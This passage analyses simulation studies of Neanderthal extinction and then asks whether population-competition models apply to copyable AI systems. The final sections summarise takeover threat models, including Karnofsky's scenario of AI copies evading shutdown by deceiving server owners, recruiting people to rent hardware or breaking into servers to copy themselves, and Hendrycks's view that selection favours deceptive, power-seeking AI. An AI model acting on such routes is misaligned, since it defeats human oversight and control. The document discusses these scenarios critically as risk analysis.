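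Neanderthal ancestry is a poor guide to relative numbers because it also depends on how often people interbred and how the expansion proceeded. If two populations simply mix, a larger modern human majority leaves less Neanderthal DNA. In an expansion, a larger majority can leave more, because a small group that picks up Neanderthal genes multiplies them as it grows. When Currat and Excoffier reduced the modern human advantage in carrying capacity from 4 times to 1.6 times, the Neanderthal share of mitochondrial DNA left by one mating per ten map squares fell from 38% to 15%. They also doubled the migration rate, so the smaller advantage may not explain the whole drop.

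The ratio probably also changed over time. Chris Stringer suggested in National Geographic's *Humans and Neanderthals had sex but not very often* that small groups of modern humans met large groups of Neanderthals in the first waves, and that the reverse was true in later waves. Tsoupas and colleagues leave out the early migrations that failed, so their single ratio applies at most to the expansion that succeeded.

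## Simulations of Ice Age Europe with climate and prey

Most of the models of spread described so far keep the food supply constant. But as the Neanderthals disappeared, Europe swung repeatedly between near-glacial cold and milder conditions, and its plants and herds changed too. Several researchers have therefore combined population models or site maps with simulated climates to test whether cold could have eliminated the Neanderthals even if modern humans had never arrived.

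### Mapping where people could live

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, mapped the land that suited each population instead of simulating people. They covered three periods: a mostly mild period from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a severe cold phase called Heinrich event 4 from 40,200 to 38,600, and a mild phase from 38,600 to 36,500. For each period, they gave a computer program the locations of dated sites, the shape of the land, and temperatures and rainfall from a climate simulation. The program searched for rules that distinguish places with sites from the rest of the map. Any place that fits the rules counts as suitable, even if nobody has found a site there.

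In the cold phase, the modelled Neanderthal range included all of Iberia, Italy and the Balkans. In the mild phase that followed, it shrank to the Mediterranean, while the modern human range expanded across most of central and southern Europe. To test whether climate had caused this contraction, Banks and colleagues applied the rules from the cold phase to the climate of the mild phase. The predicted Neanderthal range grew, so Neanderthals were apparently using only a small part of the land that suited them. Banks and colleagues concluded that modern humans had kept them out of the rest.

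This conclusion rests on five Neanderthal sites from the mild phase. Depending on how many versions of the model had to agree, the predicted range covered 46–65% of the map and contained three or four of the five sites. Banks and colleagues call this significantly better than chance at the 5% level, but their table gives probabilities of 6–14%. Even those are too low, because they leave out results equally as good as the one observed, which are usually counted. Including them gives 28–43%. The rules may still be right, but five sites are too few to test them. The corresponding test for modern humans used 24 sites and gave a clear result.

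The dates are also a problem, because Djakovic and colleagues estimate that the last Neanderthals of France and Belgium lived 40,900 to 40,500 years ago, before the cold phase began. If so, the maps can't show why Neanderthals disappeared there, only that any survivors farther south did not return when the climate improved, perhaps because modern humans were in the way or because too few Neanderthals were left.

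More recent maps suggest that Neanderthals and modern humans competed less. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) compared their habitats in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*. Manners, in *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*, reports that these overlapped by 5% or less, whereas Banks and colleagues had found a broad overlap until the last phase. A small overlap is weak evidence against competition, because the same pattern would have appeared if modern humans had driven Neanderthals off good land. According to ScienceAlert, Burke's team also found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those suited to modern humans. Burke compares links between groups to a "safety net", since people in trouble could learn where the herds were, find partners, or use a neighbour's land for a while.

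Climate was not secondary in every habitat study. The Scientist's *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens' Cousins Extinct* describes a study based on nearly 3,000 archaeological records, in which researchers concluded that cooling was a major driver of the extinction of Neanderthals and two earlier human species. Other experts doubted that the fossil record was good enough to show this. Neanderthals had also survived earlier ice ages, so cooling alone doesn't explain why they died out in this one.

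### Wider movement and better foraging

Climate could also have affected the Neanderthals by changing how far people travelled. In *Modeling Human Ecodynamics and Biocultural Interactions in the Late Pleistocene of Western Eurasia* (2011), Barton, Riel-Salvatore and colleagues inferred from 167 collections of stone tools that hunter-gatherers had begun to range more widely. They then used an agent-based model, which follows simulated individuals under set rules, to see how this affected mating. In the model, when people moved farther, the two populations interbred more often, and the larger absorbed the smaller.

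Distance matters because people who range twice as far can reach four times the area. If 0.5% of the parents in each Neanderthal generation are modern humans, half of the Neanderthals' ancestry is modern human after about 3,500 years. If the share of modern human parents rises fourfold with the area, to 2%, the same change takes less than 900 years.

Absorption of this kind requires modern humans to outnumber Neanderthals, but not to be better at anything. There is little evidence that they were more numerous when they first arrived. Like the genetic dilution model, absorption is also hard to reconcile with the lack of recent modern human ancestry in the late Neanderthals sequenced so far.

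In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading over a map as temperature and vegetation changed. His model included climate change, interbreeding and competition. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but they did not eliminate the entire Neanderthal population. He got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

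Timmermann adjusted that advantage until the simulated Neanderthals disappeared at the right time, so the result is not evidence that modern humans had it. The model could be expected to need a large advantage, because the standard competition equations require modern humans to have a carrying capacity about 26% higher even to replace Neanderthals in a single region in 5,000 years.

### More prey, longer coexistence

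Some regions had much more prey than others, so archaeologists can use the record to check the role of food. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2023) dated the end of Neanderthal tools and the start of modern human ones in 16 regions across Europe, and estimated how much prey each region could support. They used a climate simulation to calculate plant growth, and plant growth to calculate the weight of plant-eating animals per square kilometre. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* (Vidal-Cordasco, Ocio and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used this approach for the peninsula.

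The table gives their figures for animals weighing 20 to 300 kilograms in eight of the regions. Each overlap is the difference between their central dates, calculated first with the wider set of dates and then with only those from material that people had clearly handled. A gap means that Neanderthal tools disappeared before modern human tools appeared.

| Region | Medium-sized prey (kg per km²) | Overlap, wider set (years) | Overlap, stricter set (years) |
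|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean Iberia | 406 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Rhône basin | 365 | 9,500 | 2,400 |
| Ligurian region | 328 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Lower Danube | 322 | 7,900 | 6,100 |
| Adriatic region | 256 | 100 | No estimate |
| Carpathians | 176 | Gap of 2,400 | Gap of 3,800 |
| Southern Balkans | 168 | Gap of 5,600 | Gap of 5,600 |
| Britain | 104 | Gap of 1,200 | Gap of 7,200 |

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found that the two populations overlapped for significantly longer where the land could support more small and medium-sized prey. Across all the regions with dates for both populations, the correlation between medium-sized prey and length of overlap is about 0.7 with the wider set of dates and 0.8 with the stricter one. But these correlations depend heavily on the regions with no overlap. Among the 11 regions where the wider set gives an overlap, the correlation is about 0.45, which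 could easily be chance in so small a sample.

Plant growth was on average 27% lower in the four regions that the study counts as having no overlap. One of these, the Northern Meseta in Spain, qualifies only because it has no dated modern human tools from the period. The overlap estimate for northern Europe also needs revision. The study dates the first modern human tools there to about 40,000 years ago, but DNA from Ranis has since shown that modern humans were in central Germany by 47,500 years ago. The region may therefore have had an overlap of several thousand years rather than almost none, although its prey was only moderately abundant.

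It is unclear why more prey should have helped the two populations coexist. In the standard competition equations, doubling the food doubles both carrying capacities, and the weaker competitor disappears just as fast. More prey would have delayed replacement if it also meant more kinds of prey, so that the two populations could specialise. It would also have delayed replacement if neither population had much of an advantage, because replacement by chance takes longer in larger populations.

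The order of events is also odd if modern humans quickly displaced anyone they met. Modern human tools appeared along the lower Danube at least 3,500 years earlier than in the Carpathians or the southern Balkans, yet Neanderthal tools also lasted about 6,000 years longer along the Danube. Perhaps the valley was rich enough for both populations, while Neanderthals in poorer areas nearby died out without modern humans playing a part. The dating could also exaggerate the pattern, because a region with more people leaves more sites, making archaeologists more likely to find both very early modern humans and very late Neanderthals.

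### How many Neanderthals lived in Iberia?

*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) simulated the Neanderthals of Iberia as well as the spread of modern humans to the Atlantic coast of France. Yaping Shao and colleagues first estimated how suitable each part of the peninsula was for each population by comparing the simulated climate at 99 Neanderthal sites, and at 66 early Aurignacian sites in Iberia and France, with the climate elsewhere. Simulated people then had children, died, moved towards more suitable land and wandered at random.

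Shao and colleagues simulated the period from 50,000 to 38,000 years ago, starting with 1,000 Neanderthals in four places. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of three combinations of carrying capacity and growth rate, varying every setting by 10%. The carrying capacities apply to the most suitable land.

| Setting | Carrying capacity (people per 100 km²) | Maximum growth per year | Typical Neanderthal population |
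|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 5% | 2,000–3,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 2% | 500–1,500 |
| Low | 1 | 1% | About 100 |

With the high and middle settings, the Neanderthals survived both severe cold phases in the period. With the low setting, they survived only in isolated places on the coast. They died out in 10% of those runs and fell below 50 people in 60%, mostly during the first cold phase, about 48,000 years ago. The model includes an Allee effect that makes population growth negative at very low densities.

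The high setting matched the distribution of Neanderthal sites best, but Shao and colleagues consider it unlikely for the final period because so many Neanderthals would have survived unless something suddenly destroyed them. They prefer a population between the low and middle settings, about 100 to 1,500 people. This assumes that the Neanderthals disappeared because their own population was weak, which is one of the things the model is supposed to test. If modern humans displaced them, there could have been 2,000 or more Neanderthals.

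Genetic estimates don't settle how many Neanderthals lived in Iberia. Shao and colleagues scaled three estimates of the total Neanderthal population to Iberia, assuming that 5% of Neanderthals lived there, and got 250–3,500, 1,500–2,700 and 3,750–7,500 people. The last two ranges lie at or above the top of their preferred range.

The growth rates also look too high. Even the low setting allows 1% a year, more than the 0.8% that Vaesen and colleagues calculated for hunter-gatherers. The high setting lets a population double in 14 years. Slower growth would make it harder for Neanderthals to recover after a cold phase, so the model may make them too resilient.

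Shao and colleagues also simulated modern humans, who arrived in southern France and increased from about 400 to nearly 1,700 before the second cold phase almost halved their number. With the middle setting, that phase reduced the Neanderthals from 1,000 to 600, but they survived to the end of the simulation. People of mixed ancestry made up about 6% of the total with the middle setting and less than 2% with the low one. These figures depend on an assumed 1% chance of interbreeding, and no Iberian DNA supports them. In a University of Cologne statement reported by Archaeology, Shao said the two populations did not meet in most of the simulations.

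Shao and colleagues conclude that attributing the Neanderthals' disappearance solely to modern humans is unwarranted. Their model can't test this properly. Its published equations for population growth have no term for one population eating the other's food, so modern humans in the model could hardly have been the cause. The simulations do support the narrower conclusion that cold alone would not have eliminated a reasonably healthy Neanderthal population in Iberia.

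### 15,520 simulated Europes

Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo tested both possible causes in the largest set of simulations so far, published in *Science Advances* in November 2026. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* explains that they reconstructed Europe's food supply between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago at 1,000-year intervals, using climate simulations and the animals found at archaeological and fossil sites. According to a preprint that appears to be an earlier version, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, they then estimated how many people each area could support, how much prey it held, and how strongly its meat-eaters competed. They put these estimates into an agent-based model and varied the conditions.

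They used a classification tree to find out what separated the runs in which Neanderthals died out from those in which they survived. A classification tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the modern human population exceeded a certain size. A computer picks the question and threshold that best separate the two outcomes, then does the same within each resulting group, and so on.

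Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that 12,982 of the 15,520 runs fell on one branch of the tree, and that Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of those. This is presumably the branch with large modern human populations, since the article says that climate rarely drove Neanderthals to extinction unless modern humans became numerous. Кадук's news report *Почему исчезли неандертальцы* (2026) says that Neanderthals survived in 98% of cases when modern humans were few, even though worsening climates reduced their food and their numbers.

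These percentages are not the odds that modern humans caused the real extinction. The figures for the main branch imply that Neanderthals died out in at least 82% of all runs, but that share depends on how many runs had conditions that let modern humans multiply. It would have been lower if the researchers had tried more settings with few modern humans.

If the size of the modern human population was a result of the simulation rather than a setting, Neanderthal extinction could partly explain it, because modern humans would have had more food and land wherever Neanderthals had already died out. Runs with many modern humans would then tend to be runs without Neanderthals, whatever caused the extinction. The preprint reports that the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely, which is a better reason to think they were a cause.

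Timing is another weakness. A run counts as an extinction if the last Neanderthal band disappears before the simulation's end date of 27,000 years ago, some 13,000 years after the real Neanderthals disappeared. The 98.2% extinction figure therefore includes any runs in which they lasted far too long. Calculating the food supply only once per 1,000 years could also miss shorter food shortages, which would make climate look less dangerous than it was.

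### No advantage needed

According to the preprint, modern humans did not need a selective advantage to make Neanderthal extinction more likely. This seems to contradict Timmermann, who could reproduce the extinction only by giving modern humans a considerable one. The explanation may be that Neanderthal retreats became irreversible, which RexMolón describes as the central idea. Before modern humans arrived, Neanderthals could lose a region in a cold phase and later resettle it from elsewhere. Once modern humans lived nearby, they could settle the empty land first.

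A simple example shows why the number of modern humans then matters so much. Suppose that Neanderthals occupy 100 valleys and that each crisis empties 30% of occupied valleys, regardless of who lives there. Modern humans from outside the region resettle one in five of the empty valleys, and survivors in the region resettle the rest in proportion to their numbers. The Neanderthals lose 6% of their valleys per crisis on average and hold fewer than five after 49 crises. If modern humans from outside take four in five of the empty valleys instead, the Neanderthals lose 24% per crisis and reach the same point after 11.

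Neither population in this example is better at surviving or finding food. But only modern humans have a source of settlers outside the region, as in Kolodny and Feldman's model of one-way migration. The two populations are therefore in unequal positions even though neither has a selective advantage.

Кадук reports that Neanderthal groups that could move and stay in touch with others usually lasted longer than isolated ones, and according to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026), such connections helped Neanderthals survive environmental change. If a connected group dies out, its neighbours can resettle its land. Modern humans settling between groups, as Vaesen and colleagues had suggested, would have made that harder.

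Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, goes further and says the study demonstrates that modern humans' social networks were decisive. The preprint describes connectivity as the key to population stability in both species, but this does not show that modern humans were better connected. Burke's maps suggest that they were, but DNA suggests that the Neanderthal groups of the Meuse Basin were connected too. If isolation was decisive there, it must have developed after these groups lived.

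The simulations also help reconcile two findings from the 2023 study: Neanderthals disappeared from some poor regions before modern humans arrived, but survived beside them for thousands of years in some rich ones. The preprint concludes that changes in carrying capacity can't explain the continent-wide extinction, but are essential to explain where and when people lived. For example, climate could have emptied the Carpathians of Neanderthals, and modern humans elsewhere could have prevented them from returning.

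### Do the models agree for good reasons?

Most of these studies conclude that climate alone was not enough to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, but they differ on what else was needed. Their answers closely match what the researchers allowed modern humans to do to Neanderthals in the simulations.

| Study | How modern humans could affect Neanderthals | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and colleagues | Not modelled | Competition, by elimination |
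| Barton and colleagues | Interbreeding | Absorption by the larger population |
| Timmermann | Competition and interbreeding | Extinction requires a large modern human advantage |
| Shao and colleagues | Interbreeding, but no explicit competition | Neanderthals were already declining |
| Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo | Shared food and land | Extinction likely if modern humans are numerous |

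If Neanderthals and modern humans depend on the same food in a model, it will show modern humans harming Neanderthals, because every extra person leaves less for the others. In a model without shared food, the extinction will have some other cause. Counting the studies on each side therefore can't settle whether competition caused the extinction.

The studies aren't fully independent either. The 2023 and 2026 studies share two authors and much of their approach. Banks and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both attribute the Châtelperronian to Neanderthals, and both use the locations of known sites to decide what land was habitable. If Neanderthals avoided a good valley because modern humans lived there, this method may classify the valley's climate as unsuitable for Neanderthals when competition kept them out. All of the researchers also rely on radiocarbon dates near the limit of what radiocarbon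 dating can measure.

The models' agreement about climate is more convincing because the Neanderthals' survival of earlier ice ages and Sørensen's separate model also support it. Climate could still have weakened the Neanderthals or eliminated them from particular regions.

Models like these are most useful when they predict something their makers did not put in. Shao and colleagues left the site of Cardina, in northern Portugal, out of their habitat data, and their model still placed Neanderthals there at its high and middle settings. This result supports their map but not their explanation of the extinction.

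The 2026 simulations depend on how many modern humans lived in Europe before the last Neanderthals died, which archaeologists can in principle check. Any threshold from the classification tree is a number of simulated people, so it applies to the real Europe only if the model's carrying capacities are realistic. Published estimates of early modern human population density differ by a factor of more than 40. The archaeological evidence for rapid population growth also comes mostly from the later Aurignacian, when the Neanderthals had probably gone. If modern humans were still as few as Schmidt and Zimmermann's estimate of about 1,500 for western and central Europe, they may have been too few to have the effect that large populations have in the simulations.

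## Do the models apply to AI systems that can be copied?

A hunter-gatherer population growing by 0.8% a year takes almost 90 years to double, but a company with spare chips can within minutes double the number of copies of an AI model it is running. Some writers have argued that AI systems could therefore rival or outnumber people and take control from them, even if no single copy were more capable than a person.

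### The argument from copy numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier warnings, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, had mostly concerned systems far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky imagined a system that could only match what a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing, or "training", such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could then use the same computers to run a vast number of copies.

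Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and each copy needs 10^14 calculations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to fit more copies onto it, so their number could reach billions. Karnofsky argues that if they all worked together against people, they could win.

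The figure of 300 million depends on two uncertain quantities. If a copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be only 30 million. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* also questions the assumption that a developer would run millions of copies of a system on the same large cluster of chips used to train it. It forecasts that most of the computing power cloud companies are buying will go to paying customers.

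Some AI developers make that assumption. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be enough to run millions of copies of it. He adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that each copy could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software might hold it back. At those speeds, a million copies would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people.

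Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, attacking civilization over the Internet. A better-known comparison, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), likens people facing AI to gorillas, whose survival now depends on what people do. Neanderthals are a better test of how much numbers matter, because their abilities may have been close to those of modern humans, while gorillas are much less intelligent.

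But in the competition models, modern humans replace Neanderthals without planning to, whereas Karnofsky's copies have to share a goal and act on it together. So the Neanderthal case is closer to two later arguments that don't involve a coordinated attack.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems will evolve because they vary, new versions keep features of old ones, and companies and armies will spread the versions that help them compete. He expects this to favour systems that are good at gaining power, including by deception. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI takes over those roles one by one, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried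 to take it away.

### How many AI workers can the hardware run?

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how many tokens (words or pieces of words) OpenAI's models could produce a day in 2025. It put the hardware running those models at the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10^25 calculations a day. Each token from GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, took 100 to 600 billion calculations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on figures for ChatGPT's use, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

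It is harder to decide how much computing equals one worker. Epoch AI considered three answers.

| What counts as one worker | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| The estimated computing power of a human brain, 10^15 calculations per second | About 100,000 |
| The tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take a person a working day | 2.4–24 million |
| The tokens a person "thinks" in a working day, at 380 words a minute | 80 million |

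Epoch AI combined the two token methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. Changing only the definition of a worker changes the estimate by a factor of 800. By comparison, the highest and lowest published estimates of the Neanderthal population differ by a factor of 14.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world's chips could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that carries out tasks by itself. The supply of a particular kind of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of that memory from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

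Those chips could run about 33 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. Because the agents run day and night, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

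These estimates measure hours of work regardless of quality, so an agent that spends all night on a task it can't do still counts as several workers. They also depend on how much text an agent has to keep in context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from one large model. The lower figures are for the long documents and histories that agents work through.

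Other estimates are much lower. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculated that even if AI could do every white-collar task, there were only enough chips to replace about 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

### The ratio formula applied to AI

Going from 1% to 99% of the combined total takes 9.2/*d* years, where *d* is the yearly growth-rate difference. If a population multiplies by a fixed factor every year, its growth rate is the natural logarithm of that factor. The table omits human population growth, which is less than 1% a year and adds only days or weeks to the time in the fastest-growing cases.

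| What is growing | Growth per year | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold | 10.0 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2.6-fold | 9.6 |
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size | 3.4-fold | 7.5 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 6.0 |
| Agents of a fixed ability that a given sum can pay for | 13-fold | 3.6 |

The 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold figures come from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026). Agent capacity grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips run agents more efficiently. The figure for growth in new sales comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You 2026). If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. The 13-fold figure reflects falling prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price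 of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023.

A growth rate of 4.6-fold a year is more than 800 times the 0.18% a year that would have let modern humans replace Neanderthals in 5,000 years. Such fast growth also makes the starting number of AIs less important. Li and Bye's 33 to 170 million top agents would make up between 0.4% and 2% of a combined population with the world's 8.3 billion people, while the 8 billion full-time equivalents from the cheaper model would make up about half. The highest of these counts is 240 times the lowest, but at 4.6-fold growth a year, AI would go from the lowest to the highest in only 3.6 years.

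None of this is a forecast. Growth from 1% to 99% requires capacity to increase almost 10,000-fold. If raw computing power kept contributing its current share of that growth, the world would need about 300 times as much of it in six years. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, and growth in raw computing power may be slowing already. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025.

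### Hardware as carrying capacity

Neanderthals or modern humans needed centuries to fill an empty valley, but AI copies can fill a new data centre almost as soon as it opens. The number of copies therefore stays close to the hardware limit, and the growth rates in the table mostly measure how fast people build and improve hardware. Such growth is a change in carrying capacity, which most of the Neanderthal models hold fixed.

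Electricity may limit the number of AI agents in some places. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Multiplying that figure by a data centre's available power gives its carrying capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the highest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that rate continued for six more years, the largest site would have about 150 times the capacity of today's largest, which would be hard to supply from any existing grid.

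AI systems that do physical work are also limited by how fast robots can be built. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that people can copy software almost instantly but have to build each robot in a factory from components.

For now, people also decide how much hardware to build and what to run on it. The competition equations don't include this kind of control by one population over another. Neanderthals did not feed modern humans or decide how many of them there would be. The relationship between people and AI is currently closer to that between farmers and livestock. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, but their numbers give them no power, because people control their food and breeding.

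Control over the hardware is also divided. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer that wanted to run ten times as many copies would have to persuade those companies to provide the machines, and a government could stop them from doing so.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that people could switch off the servers. He replied that a large population of AI systems would probably find property safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting people to rent it for them or by deceiving a company about what its own servers were doing. He added that even if people deliberately ran very few human-level systems, a single system that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more servers.

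In the second scenario, computers that run other software are like an uninhabited valley with plenty of game. The scenario is less plausible when computing power is scarce, because owners notice missing capacity sooner and rents are higher. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that it was becoming scarce in 2026, since token use was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce tokens grew 3.4-fold. Still, the Neanderthal models would start to apply at the point Karnofsky identifies, when AI systems could obtain hardware without people's consent, because people would then no longer decide how much the systems grew.

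Small numbers would also be less dangerous for AI than they were for Neanderthals. A few bad winters or a shortage of partners can wipe out a population of 50 people. If no copies of an AI model are running, anyone who has kept the file can start it again years later. The nearest equivalent for human populations is the supply of new migrants from Africa in Kolodny and Feldman's model.

### What would AI and people compete for?

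People need food, water and living space, whereas AI needs chips and electricity, so the competition coefficient between them must now be very small.

A small competition coefficient doesn't guarantee coexistence if numbers can grow without limit. Suppose the Earth can support 8.3 billion people, and each AI worker uses a thousandth of the land and energy one person needs. With 830 billion AI workers, there would be room for only 90% as many people, and with 8.3 trillion there would be room for none. This would happen only if people kept building data centres with land and energy they needed for themselves, or were unable to stop the building.

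Competition for paid work could come much sooner. Epoch AI describes a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. At those prices, an employer has a strong reason to use the AI, however many engineers there are.

This does not mean that AI will take most jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) sets out three possibilities, which could occur together: AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. In the competition models, a new kind of job corresponds to a new food source, and its effect depends on whether people, AI systems or both can do the work.

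*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, separates the number of AI workers (the intensive margin) from the share of tasks they can do (the extensive margin). These correspond roughly to population size and overlap in diet. If AI can do half of all paid tasks, then once there are enough AI workers to do that half, making a hundred times as many takes no further work from people, just as Gause's *Paramecium bursaria* survived on yeast that its competitor left alone. If AI can do every task, people have no tasks to themselves, and the number of AI workers mainly determines how quickly employers can replace them. On Milkweed's estimate, chips would at first be the bottleneck. At 4.6-fold annual growth, AI would go from matching 1% of the world's knowledge workers to matching all of them in three years.

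AI could outnumber people in one occupation long before it outnumbered them worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies employed around 10,000 people, so 7 million digital workers able to do the same work would outnumber them 700 to one. Local majorities also matter in the models of a moving front, where modern humans need only outgrow the Neanderthals in the next valley. A majority in AI research would be especially important, because discoveries there can raise the number of copies in every other occupation.

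Losing a job is also different from dying out. People can live on savings, pensions, rent or taxes on companies that use AI, and they can vote for all of these. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control over institutions while staying alive, as numerous as before and possibly well fed. A head count would not detect that loss, so the ratio formula can't predict when it would happen.

The formula fits rivalry between AI models much better. Two models that run on the same chips and do the same work compete for a single limited resource. If one model gains on the other by 20% a month, it goes from 1% to 99% of their combined use in a little over four years, even if the total number of chips never changes. This is the kind of selection Hendrycks describes. But customers and developers choose which models to spread, and they can select for obedience as well as profit. Whether selection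 favours systems that seek power depends on whether buyers can recognise such systems and are willing to pay more to avoid them.

### One model, a million copies

A million copies of one AI model may not vary in their opinions and mistakes as much as a million people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran one to three of their smartest models in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Population geneticists similarly distinguish a population's census size from its much smaller effective size.

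Shared origins make rare failures more serious. Suppose that 100 unrelated AI systems each have a 1% chance of behaving dangerously in some new situation. On average one of them will, and people can use the other 99 to help contain it. If the 100 are copies of one model, there may instead be a 1% chance that all of them behave dangerously at once. Copies may also share weaknesses that people could exploit, so a trick that disables one may disable them all, whereas no Ice Age disease or accident would have affected every modern human in the same way.

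Similar copies don't necessarily work together. They may have different instructions, employers and information, and two copies of one model can argue opposite sides of a lawsuit. Some people expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems' goals differ from people's and they are willing to cooperate. That is true, but it assumes they are willing to cooperate, which is the most important part of the conclusion. His head count is evidence of how much damage a coordinated population could do, but not of how likely coordination is.

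Copies can also share knowledge in a way that people can't. Epoch AI suggests that millions of copies could learn from their work and pool the results. A new copy doesn't need to grow up or spend years learning from an expert. Because an AI system's skills are stored in a file, it can't lose them just because few copies exist, as small groups can in the culture model of Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki.

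### Can numbers be separated from capability?

Currie and Meneganzin's objection to treating population size as a separate cause is even stronger for AI. People pay to run a model because it does useful work, so a more capable model earns its developer more money to buy chips. *GATE* includes this loop, with economic growth leading to more investment in AI. The loop resembles the feedback between culture and population in Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki's model, which is probably the Neanderthal model closest to the way AI is growing.

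The loop can weaken if there isn't enough paid work. Li and Bye calculate that leading AI companies' revenues would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold annually. But if only a fifth of the computing power in their main estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Demand will have to grow even faster, prices will fall, or many of the possible agents will have nothing to do because customers' budgets, rather than chips, set the carrying capacity.

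A developer can also trade capability for numbers directly. The chips that could run 1.9 billion agents with the cheaper model could run only 33 to 170 million with the best ones. Switching to the cheaper model would multiply the number of agents by 11 to 58, but it would not make AI that many times as powerful. Neanderthals and modern humans could at least be counted without first choosing how capable each individual should be.

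Numbers can still matter independently of capability when something else determines who gets the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If a Chinese and an American company had equally good models and each could use only the chips in its own country, the American company could run about seven times as many copies. That advantage would come from location, as modern humans' advantage would have if Africa simply had room for more bands than Europe.
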